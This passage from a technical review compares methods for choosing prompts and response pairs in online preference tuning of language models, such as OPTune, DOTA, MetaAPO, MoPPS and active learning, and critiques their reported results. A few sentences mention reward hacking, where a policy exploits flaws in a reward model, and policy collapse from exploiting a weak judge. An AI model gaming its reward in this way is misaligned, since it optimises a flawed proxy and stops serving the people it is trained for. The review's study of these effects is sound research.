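| 70% | Lowest scores | 16.45 | 57.65 |
| 70% | At random | 15.39 | 57.27 |
| 50% | Lowest scores | 15.63 | 56.91 |
| 50% | At random | 15.28 | 57.31 |

At ρ = 0.7, OPTune beat both random choice and full generation. At ρ = 0.5, it led random choice by only 0.35 points on AlpacaEval and did worse on the benchmarks. Most of that deficit came from school mathematics, where OPTune scored 39.88 and random choice 42.00. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 15% has a standard error of roughly one point, and chance could explain every difference in the AlpacaEval column.

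The AlpacaEval results also weaken one of the reasons for choosing prompts carefully. Chen and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, reusing a random half of the responses made the model significantly worse at following instructions. Yet on AlpacaEval, random choice at ρ = 0.5 scored only 0.15 points below full generation, which leaves little lost performance for a better selection rule to recover.

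OPTune's advantage was clearer on 300 prompts from the LIMA dataset, where GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Zephyr-7B-beta's. OPTune beat random prompt selection at every ratio tested. With the ordinary DPO loss, OPTune at ρ = 0.7 matched or beat full generation in the first and third rounds and fell slightly behind in the second.

Chen and colleagues also asked eight student volunteers to compare responses to 50 of these prompts. The volunteers preferred OPTune at ρ = 0.7 in 24.07% of ratings and random choice at the same ratio in 14.81%, with ties in the rest. Against full generation, OPTune won 23.44% and lost 25.00%. Chen and colleagues report 200 ratings per comparison, but no whole number of wins out of 200 comes to 24.07%, so the actual number is unclear. The smallest totals that fit the percentages are 54 for the first comparison and 64 for the second. With 54 ratings, OPTune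 would have won 13 and lost 8, which could easily happen by chance.

### Why low scores tend to rise

The main evidence for OPTune's rule is how the reward changed between rounds. Chen and colleagues split the prompts into halves by the score of the preferred response and measured how much each half improved in the next round. The lower half contributed 68.6% of the total gain, and they concluded that low-scoring prompts offer larger gains.

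However, low scores tend to rise when the policy responds to the same prompts again, even if it has learned nothing. The policy samples its responses at random, so some prompts score low only because it happened to write a poor response. A new response will usually score closer to the prompt's average, an effect called regression to the mean.

An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose all prompts are equally hard, the policy never changes, and scores vary only by luck, following a standard normal distribution. The lower-scoring half of the prompts then averages −0.80. New responses to those prompts average zero, a gain of 0.80. Regenerating the upper half as well would lower its average by 0.80, leaving the overall average unchanged.

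In Chen and colleagues' experiment the policy did improve, so the gain was partly real. Suppose training raises every prompt's expected score by the same amount g, while regression to the mean adds d to the lower half and subtracts d from the upper half. The lower half's share of the total gain is

$$\frac{g+d}{2g} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2g}$$

For the share to be 68.6%, d must be about 0.37 times g. If scores follow a normal distribution and rose by half a standard deviation on average, luck would need to account for only about 23% of the variation between prompts. The whole split could therefore arise even if every prompt had the same room for improvement.

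Chen and colleagues could have checked this by drawing a second set of responses from the unchanged policy and seeing how much the lower half rose, but they don't report such a test. High-scoring prompts may well have less room to improve, but the 68.6% figure can't show how much less.

Regression to the mean suggests another reason OPTune might work. By keeping the highest-scoring responses, it collects responses that scored well by luck. In the extreme case above, the reused half averages 0.80 and the regenerated half averages zero, so the training data average 0.40. Full generation and random reuse would both average zero. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most in DPO, so keeping high-scoring responses could help even if training on low-scoring prompts has no special benefit. The advantage shrinks as the policy improves. Once new responses score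 0.80 higher on average, regenerating everything gives data that are just as good.

The reward model may also overrate some of the retained responses. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model, was more frequent and more severe at higher scores. Its selection method, Pre-PPO, also favors low-scoring prompts, partly because they are less prone to reward hacking. OPTune avoids generating new responses to high-scoring prompts but keeps training on the old responses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that OPTune depends heavily on the accuracy of the reward model.

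### Comparing scores across prompts

OPTune's ranking also assumes that a score of 2 means the same thing for every prompt. Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it, a single score "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning".

In the ten-prompt example, the reward model would fit the human comparisons equally well if it scored every response to prompt J 3 points higher. But J would then rise from last place to fifth after the first round, and OPTune would regenerate the responses to prompt E instead. J may rank last because the policy answers it badly, or because the reward model gives low scores to all responses to prompts of that kind. In the second case, OPTune would keep regenerating responses to a prompt that the policy already answers well.

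The offsets are unlikely to be completely arbitrary, since one network scores all the prompts and has to generalize between them, but they can still differ by type of task. Pre-PPO normalizes the scores within each task domain before selecting prompts, because scores were distributed differently in different domains. This corrects for differences between domains such as mathematics and creative writing, but not between two prompts in the same domain.

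Better training data could reduce the problem at its source. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. It argues that these comparisons can improve label quality because the rewards differ more on average. They would also help put all the scores on one scale.

Developers can also avoid comparing raw scores. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much the preference varies between pairs of their responses. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change this measure. In tests with human annotations from UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on the whole dataset. Measuring the variance requires several responses to each prompt, so the method saves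 labels and training time but does little to reduce generation.

### Sampling from clusters of prompts

DOTA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, tests a few prompts of each kind and then generates more responses for the kinds the policy handles worst. It uses the reward model only to pick the better of two responses. It estimates the value of a pair from the policy's probabilities, using preference perplexity, which is high when the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Constant offsets in the reward scores therefore don't affect the choice of prompts.

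In a warm-up step, the policy first generates pairs of responses for a random 3% of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues use these pairs to fine-tune an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They train it to place each prompt close to its own pair of responses and far from the pairs of other prompts. This should separate prompts that have similar wording but call for very different answers.

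A standard algorithm then sorts all the prompts into clusters. Zhang and colleagues used 125 clusters for HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found any number from 50 to 250 worked well.

The last step treats the clusters as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The gambler must balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others. DOTA repeatedly picks the cluster with the highest value of

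$$\bar v_j + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_j+1}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{K}{1+N}$$

Here v̄ⱼ is the average preference perplexity of the pairs generated so far from cluster j, nⱼ is the number of times DOTA has sampled that cluster, N is the number of samples from all clusters, and K is the number of clusters. The policy generates pairs for some prompts from the chosen cluster, DOTA updates the averages, and DOTA repeats this until 30% of all prompts have pairs. The policy then trains only on these pairs, and the next round begins.

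The second term is a bonus for clusters that DOTA has rarely sampled. With 125 clusters and 125 samples so far, the bonus is about 2.2 for a cluster sampled once and 1.0 for a cluster sampled nine times. After 1,000 total samples, the same counts give bonuses of only 0.33 and 0.15, so the choice depends mostly on the measured averages.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on HH-RLHF using three rounds of online DPO. They measured compute in EFLOPs, units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The first average in the table covers nine benchmarks with right answers, and the second covers four open-ended tests judged by language models.

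| Model | Prompts used | EFLOPs | Benchmarks with right answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | All | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30%, random | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30%, DOTA | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | All | 10.95 | 52.90 | 72.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30%, random | 3.29 | 49.44 | 69.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30%, DOTA | 3.42 | 52.60 | 73.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | All | 6.31 | 45.79 | 73.72 |
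| Qwen3-1.7B | 30%, random | 1.76 | 42.89 | 69.21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30%, DOTA | 1.88 | 45.57 | 72.93 |

DOTA came within a point of full generation in every case, with less than a third of the compute. It beat random choice by 2.7 to 4.7 points, a far larger lead than OPTune's. That lead, based on scores averaged over three runs, is stronger evidence that the choice of prompts matters. But DOTA's random control was also weaker, because it trained on only 30% of the prompts and so made far fewer updates, while OPTune's still trained on a pair for every prompt.

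Zhang and colleagues also replaced the bandit with simpler rules on Llama-3-8B. Sampling equally from every cluster gave an average of 39.65 on the benchmarks with right answers, barely better than random choice, so clustering alone adds little. Always taking the cluster with the highest measured average gave 40.87. The full method reached 42.79, so favoring difficult clusters and giving neglected ones a bonus both seem to matter.

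The benefit of the warm-up is harder to judge because two results conflict. With no warm-up data, Llama-3-8B's open-ended average was 60.38, only 1.5 points below the full method and well above random choice. In another comparison, the version with an untrained embedding model had exactly the same accuracy and nearly the same cost as random choice for all three models. The identical accuracy figures suggest a copying error. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the warm-up may fail for unusual prompts, since a 3% sample of the collection may contain nothing like them.

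Counting operations also understates the advantage of choosing prompts before generating. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that generates responses for every prompt and then trains on the best 30% of pairs. On Llama-3-8B it needed 10.80 EFLOPs, nearly twice as many as DOTA, for about the same accuracy. The difference between this version and full training implies that generation takes only about a third of the operations in a full run, but it usually takes far more than a third of the time.

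The bandit may cancel out some of this saving. DOTA needs the results from one cluster before it can pick the next, so the policy has to generate responses in many smaller batches. Small batches leave GPUs partly idle, and a count of operations doesn't include idle time.

Zhang and colleagues compared DOTA with three other selection methods, all of which generate responses for every prompt before selecting. They did not compare it with OPTune. The DOTA and OPTune studies used different models, prompts and tests, so their results don't show which rule chooses better prompts.

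### Combining stored and new pairs

OPTune and DOTA are designed for cases where the policy has to write all the training responses. A developer who already has a good offline dataset can instead generate new responses only where the stored pairs no longer fit the policy. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, MetaAPO.

MetaAPO starts by checking how well the policy fits each stored pair. It computes the quantity

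$$\ell = \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)$$

which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. A small neural network converts this number into a weight w between 0 and 1. A high weight means that the stored pair is still useful as it is. The policy generates new responses to the prompt with probability 1 − w, writing eight of them, and the reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair. The loss for that prompt then combines both pairs:

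$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stored}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

MetaAPO trains only on prompts that receive new responses in that round, so the weight w affects a new pair's average contribution through both how often the pair is generated and its share of the loss. If w is 0.8, MetaAPO generates a new pair 20% of the time and gives it 20% of the loss, so the new pair's average contribution is 0.04. If w is 0.2, the average contribution is 0.64. The stored pair contributes 0.16 on average in both cases.

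Every eight updates during training, the small network compares recent stored and new pairs and learns to lower w for the kinds of stored pairs whose new counterparts have the higher ℓ. This rule favors new pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, whereas DOTA looks for clusters whose new pairs the policy ranks wrongly. Both methods did well in their own tests, so it's unclear which kind of new pair is more worth generating.

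Yang and colleagues used the 64,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and trained their reward model on the same data, so the new labels added no human judgement. On average, MetaAPO generated and labelled 42% fewer responses than standard online DPO. In practice the saving is in generation, because scoring responses with a reward model takes very little compute, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a saving in annotation.

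With Llama-3.1-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 43.2% for MetaAPO, 40.0% for online DPO and 25.2% for offline DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, MetaAPO led online DPO by only one point, and offline DPO scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations. The AlpacaEval win rates are against GPT-4o, so they aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues'.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time on the Llama model.

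| Version | Prompts with new responses | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAPO | 58.4% | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| Random half of the prompts | 50.0% | 38.5 | 37.3 |
| Prompts with ℓ below a fixed threshold | 53.3% | 42.9 | 40.7 |
| All prompts | 100% | 42.0 | 40.2 |
| Equal loss weights for stored and new pairs | 67.1% | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| Fixed formula in place of the small network | 61.1% | 40.5 | 38.3 |

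Choosing prompts at random lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 4.7 points, although part of that drop may come from generating fewer responses. A fixed threshold on ℓ recovered almost all of the drop on AlpacaEval and about half of it on Arena-Hard, so much of the benefit doesn't require a learned rule. MetaAPO's weighting of the two losses mattered at least as much on AlpacaEval, where equal weights lowered the win rate by 5.5 points even though more prompts got new responses.

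Yang and colleagues also report that MetaAPO took 52.9% less time than online DPO. Skipping 42% of the prompts can save at most 42% of the time if each remaining prompt takes as long as before, so some of the reduction must have another cause.

### Predicting which problems give usable pairs

Choosing prompts is easier when software can check the answers. A pass rate, the probability that the policy solves a problem, means the same thing for every problem, so it avoids the offsets that complicate reward scores. It also determines how often generation produces a usable training signal. Online DPO needs at least one correct and one incorrect response to make a pair, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every response receives the same reward.

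If the policy solves a problem with probability p and writes n independent responses, all of them are correct with probability pⁿ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of a usable pair is what remains:

$$P(\text{usable pair}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | Almost 100% |
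| 20% or 80% | 32% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 5% or 95% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 1% or 99% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

With groups of eight responses per problem, getting one usable group takes about 8 responses on average at a pass rate of 50% and about 24 at 5%. The number of wasted responses also changes during training, since problems that start near a 50% pass rate may end up near 100%.

Dynamic sampling, a common remedy, generates responses for more problems than the update needs and discards the unusable groups. This improves the training data but requires more generation. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead predict each problem's pass rate before generating responses.

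The MoPPS method keeps two running counts for each problem, one for correct responses and one for incorrect ones. Both start at 1. If the policy then solves a problem in 6 of 8 attempts, the counts become 7 and 3, for an estimated pass rate of 70%. Because the policy keeps changing, MoPPS shrinks the old counts toward 1 before adding new results. Suppose it halves their distance from 1 each time, and the policy later solves the same problem in all 8 attempts. The old counts shrink to 4 and 2, and adding the 8 correct responses makes them 12 and 2, for an estimate of 86%.

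To choose a batch, MoPPS draws a random pass rate for each problem from the range that problem's counts make plausible. It then picks the problems whose draws are closest to 50%. Problems with few attempts have a wide range, so MoPPS selects some of them and improves its estimates of their pass rates. The calculation takes almost no time compared with generating text.

Qu and colleagues trained two reasoning models with GRPO on competition mathematics. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

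| Choice of problems | Score, 1.5B model | Responses | Score, 7B model | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.17 | – | 54.95 | – |
| Random | 48.57 | 737,000 | 59.31 | 287,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 52.00 | 2,933,000 | 62.42 | 1,147,000 |
| MoPPS | 51.83 | 737,000 | 62.20 | 287,000 |

MoPPS nearly matched dynamic sampling while using a quarter of the responses. It also beat choosing prompts at random, though this may be partly because the random runs on mathematics collapsed during training. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, training with MoPPS was up to 1.8 times faster than with random choice.

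Avoiding unusable groups can't be the only reason for the improvement. Qu and colleagues also ran PPO on the puzzles with one response per problem, so there were no groups to compare, and MoPPS still raised accuracy from 62.3% to 69.1%. Medium-difficulty problems seem to provide a better training signal in themselves, at least for this kind of task.

MoPPS has to try a problem before it can make an estimate specific to that problem, which is a drawback in short runs. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) addresses this with a small model that uses the problem's text as well as past results. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) instead has a smaller language model attempt every problem 16 times before training begins, and uses its pass rates as initial estimates.

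Sha and colleagues also account for how certain a pass-rate estimate is. If the policy is known to solve a problem half the time, eight responses have a 99% chance of giving a usable group. If all pass rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely, the average is still 50%, but the chance is only 78%. ThinkPrior therefore ranks problems by the probability of a usable group, averaged over the plausible pass rates.

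The comparison covers several methods in the same training setup, which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 problems for 60 updates. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Responses per update | Unusable groups in the first ten updates | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64 | 37.9% | 54.5% |
| MoPPS | 64 | 42.5% | 56.1% |
| ThinkPrior | 64 | 13.8% | 56.1% |
| Dynamic sampling | 138 | 36.2% | 60.5% |
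| ThinkPrior with dynamic sampling | 123 | 15.8% | 60.5% |

MoPPS did no better than random choice at avoiding unusable groups in the first ten updates, when it had little history. But over the first 30 updates, it wasted 621 responses, compared with 749 for random choice. Its 1.6-point lead in accuracy was close to the lead of about 2 points on the same test in Qu and colleagues' longer runs.

Reducing the number of unusable groups did not reliably improve the model. Sha and colleagues ran ThinkPrior 16 times with the smaller model's estimates and 16 times without them. The estimates cut unusable groups in the first ten updates by 55%, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.5.

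Combined with dynamic sampling, ThinkPrior kept the same accuracy with 10.6% fewer responses, a reduction of about 875 per run. Preparing the estimates took 4,000 responses from the smaller model. If the compute needed for a response is proportional to the size of the model, a developer would have to use the estimates for about two runs to save as much compute as preparing them took. If the smaller model's responses need as much compute as the larger one's, it would take five runs.

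## Choosing which responses to have judged, and whether it beats random choice

When experts judge the responses, labels can cost far more than the computing needed to generate them. A developer can then have the policy generate many responses to each prompt and pay for a judgement only on the pair it is likely to learn the most from. This is a form of active learning, in which a model's current state determines which data people label. Unlike OPTune and DOTA, which reduce the amount of generation, this approach generates more responses to reduce the number of labels needed.

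Published tests disagree on how much it helps to choose which responses are judged. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a model trained offline on 200,000. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that random pairs worked about as well as actively chosen ones.

### Choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagrees

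Asghari's group at Google DeepMind started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through SFT, and used 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which can form 120 pairs, and the judge compares the two responses in one of those pairs. The judge's choices train a reward model. The policy then learns from the reward model's predictions through reinforcement learning, not DPO.

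To choose the pair, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks called heads to the reward model. Each head takes the reward model's internal representation of a response as input and outputs its own score. The heads start from different random weights, and part of each one never changes. Their scores therefore tend to be similar for the kinds of responses the judge has already compared and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

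Each head z predicts how likely the judge is to prefer one response to the other. The rule picks the pair for which these predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{y_1,\,y_2}\; \mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y_1) - r_z(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose there are only four heads and four responses. Every head gives responses A and B a score of 1 and response C a score of −2. The heads disagree about response D, which they score 3, 2, 0 and −1. Since B scores the same as A, the table leaves out B's pairs with C and D.

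| Prediction | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A beats C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| D beats C | 99% | 98% | 88% | 73% | 90% | 0.011 |
| A beats D | 12% | 27% | 73% | 88% | 50% | 0.099 |

The rule sends A and D to the judge because the heads disagree about which will win. If the judge prefers A, heads 1 and 2 were wrong, and training changes them most. The average prediction for A against B is also 50%, but every head predicts 50% for that pair, so neither answer would show that one head is better than another. The heads disagree just as much about D's score when D faces C, but they all predict that D will win, so the judge's answer would probably change them little.

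An example from the experiments shows the same pattern. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the response pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

### What the tenfold saving includes

The offline method in the comparison collects all its labels on the SFT model's responses, trains a reward model on those labels, and then trains the policy. The tenfold figure therefore combines the benefit of online learning with the benefit of choosing pairs. To separate them, Asghari and colleagues also trained an online version that sends the judge two of the 16 responses, chosen at random. This version did much better than the offline method, and choosing pairs by variance improved the win rate further. They quantified only the combined saving in labels.

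The online version has other advantages over the offline one. It trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses as well as the judged pair, and it adds a second batch of unlabeled prompts at every step. It also needed a correction to remain stable, because earlier online runs had improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. The basic training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats the other one, minus one half. The researchers added a small positive constant to this signal, which they call an "affirmative nudge", and this prevented the deterioration without a lower learning rate.

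The offline method uses about four responses per label, two for the judge and two for training the policy. The online versions have to generate about 32, eight times as many. But if the actively trained model needs only a tenth of the labels, the totals are similar, at roughly 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels online and 800,000 for 200,000 labels offline. The online responses are still harder to generate in parallel.

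Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold saving. They fitted each method's win rate after n labels with the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

where a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. Their experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If either levels off earlier, the 1,000-fold figure no longer holds.

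In these experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human raters. The simulation sampled each choice from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy, but the noise had exactly the form that the method assumes. Human raters also disagree with one another and make systematic mistakes, either of which might wrongly lead an ensemble-based method to request more labels. The same reward model also measured the final win rates, which favors any method that quickly learns that model's particular preferences.

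### Active preference learning

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that chooses pairs using DPO's implicit rewards, so it needs neither an ensemble nor a separate reward model. The model writes two responses to each of several thousand prompts, and GPT-4 judges the 128 pairs whose two responses differ most in implicit reward. The researchers then retrain the model from its original weights on all the labels collected so far and repeat the cycle.

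This rule selects pairs on which the policy is confident, because it may be wrong about some of them. In the four-response example, A, B and D each have an average score of 1, and C has −2. A rule based on the largest average gap would send the judge a pair containing C, while the variance rule selects A and D.

Confident mistakes are valuable because the DPO gradient gives them more weight. When a pair's implicit rewards differ by 2, its weight is 0.88 if the judge disagrees with the policy's ranking and 0.12 if the judge agrees. The rule, which favors large gaps, therefore depends on the policy being wrong often enough. A policy whose confidence was accurate would be wrong on 12% of pairs with a gap of 2, and their average weight would be 0.21. A pair with no gap always has a weight of 0.5, so such a policy would learn more from the pairs that the rule rejects.

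Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the selected pairs. They also tried a combined rule that first picks prompts with high entropy, where the policy's responses are hard to predict. They tested the rules on completing movie reviews positively, with a 774-million-parameter model, and on summarizing Reddit posts, with an 805-million-parameter model. The win rates below are averages over nine runs, measured against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

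| Task | Labels | Random | Largest implicit gap | Entropy, then implicit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Movie reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Movie reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

The standard errors are about one point or less, so several of these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But the gains are much smaller than a tenfold saving. On summaries, the gap rule did slightly better with 384 labels than random choice with 512. The rules made no clear difference with the first 128 labels. Implicit rewards all start at zero, so there are no gaps to rank at that stage.

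The method also generates 16 to 31 pairs for every pair it sends to be judged. Muldrew and colleagues assume that labels cost more than generating these pairs and repeatedly retraining the model.

### Testing against random pairs

Oh and colleagues tested the combined rule on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used 10,000 examples per task and trained each policy for 625 steps with online DPO. The judges were three open reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. The table shows selected results, averaged over three runs. Win rates are against the SFT model, and the judge used in training also picked the winners.

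| Task | Policy | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% |
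| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Random choice had a higher average than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge. It also won all six comparisons in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, the actively trained policy did no better than the SFT model it started from.

Active choice helped most in runs prone to collapse, where the policy exploits a weak reward model and loses general ability. On harmlessness, it kept Gemma-2B from collapsing with either Beaver or DeBERTa as judge. But this protection wasn't reliable. On the instruction task with DeBERTa, Llama runs with active choice varied enormously and lost far more ability on average than those with random choice, though with three runs per setting, a single collapse can determine the average.

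One cycle of generating, selecting and updating also took 20.2 times as long with active choice as with random choice (180.9 seconds compared with 8.95). Much of the extra time is specific to this rule, which requires generating responses to a large pool of prompts and calculating their probabilities before discarding most of them. An ensemble of small heads adds much less work once the 16 responses exist.

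### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues compared active choice with random choice within online tuning. Random choice was also the stronger control in the OPTune experiments. Both groups found that random pairs work well online, but they differ on how much a better choice of pairs can improve results.

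They also measured uncertainty differently. An ensemble can distinguish a close comparison from an unfamiliar one, as the table of four heads shows, but a single policy's implicit rewards cannot. The entropy measure also tends to favor prompts with long answers, because it adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, so their results provide little evidence about ensembles.

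Whether a method uses a reward model may matter even more. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the judged pair trains the reward model, which then scores other pairs used to train the policy. Online DPO trains the policy directly on the judged pair. Two responses of similar quality may help a reward model make finer distinctions but provide little training signal for DPO.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They used an ensemble much like Asghari and colleagues' to select pairs from the responses of 30 models, following different selection rules. One rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the most uncertain predicted preference. Two others favor pairs with large differences in quality. DRTS draws a plausible score at random for each response and pairs the highest with the lowest, while DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest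 plausible difference. They then trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model on the pairs each rule selected. The table shows the gain over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Policy after DPO, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

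InfoMax was worse than random choice for DPO but about as good, or slightly better, for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the policy column and 0.02 in the reward model column as significant, so only InfoMax's worse result for DPO clearly exceeds the noise. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better policies than 60,000 randomly chosen pairs.

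These results don't carry over directly to online tuning. Responses from 30 models of different sizes vary more in quality than responses from a single policy, so large gaps are easier to find. The experiment also reduced only the number of labels, because all 30 models still answered every prompt. Oh and colleagues' rule also selected for large gaps, but it measured them with the policy's own implicit rewards, which may be a poor guide to quality early in training.

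The amount of data could also matter, though the evidence is mixed. In the movie review experiment, active choice led random choice by 6 points after 256 labels but by only 2 points after 768, partly because win rates near 90% leave less room for improvement. Asghari and colleagues project a growing advantage over offline training, but make no such projection for the advantage over random pairs.

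A single experiment could settle most of this disagreement. Researchers would start every run from the same model, generate 16 fresh responses to each prompt, and choose a pair to have judged either at random or by implicit reward gap, ensemble variance or predicted quality difference. For each rule, they would train one policy with DPO on the judged pairs and another through a reward model. If ensemble variance beat random choice only when training used a reward model, the way the labels are used would explain the disagreement. If it beat random choice with both training methods, the better uncertainty estimate would be the likelier explanation.

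The experiment would need budgets from a few hundred to at least 100,000 labels, enough repeated runs to count collapses, and a final judge not used in training. Human labels for at least some runs would show whether the simulated savings are real. The results should include both the number of labels and the computing time needed to reach a given win rate.

### Exploration bonuses

All these rules choose among responses that already exist. If the policy almost never writes the best kind of response, the judge won't see it, however well the rule chooses. Exploration bonuses address this by changing the training objective so that the policy writes responses that are less familiar.

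Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that ordinary online DPO can fail in this way. In their example there are only two possible responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. With a fixed probability, online DPO stays clearly below the best policy for at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{8\beta}\Big)$$

rounds. At β = 0.03 this is only about 32 rounds, but at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. It is a worst case, and a good SFT model may already write the better response often enough.

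Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \log \pi(\tilde y|x)$$

Here ỹ is a response sampled from the reference model, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimizing the extra term shifts probability from the reference model's usual responses to others. The DPO term counteracts this shift when the judge's choices show that the new responses are worse.

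Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap to the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes about four times as many labels. The bound also contains the factor exp(2R), where R is the range of possible rewards. At R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the bound describes how the gap shrinks but is far too loose for a developer to use it to estimate how many labels to buy.

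In a small test with Llama-3-8B, XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval after three rounds, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so this lead may be due to chance.

Choosing what to compare with the new responses is also difficult. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that XPO's comparisons with the reference model can waste labels. Suppose the reference model nearly always writes a bad response, and two better ones exist. Both beat the bad response almost every time, so the comparisons don't reveal which of the two is better. Taking both responses from the current policy can fail too, because the policy may keep writing the same two poor responses and never write a good one.

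Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard of comparison improves during training. Their guarantee concerns regret, the policy's total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds. It grows at most in proportion to

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

apart from logarithmic terms and factors that depend on the problem. At β = 0.1, halving the average shortfall takes about 4.3 times as many rounds, slightly more than under a √T bound. In exchange, the bound avoids exponential factors such as exp(2R). But Li and Yan prove it only for a fixed list of possible responses with no prompts, and the bound grows with the length of that list. For a language model, the list would contain every possible text.

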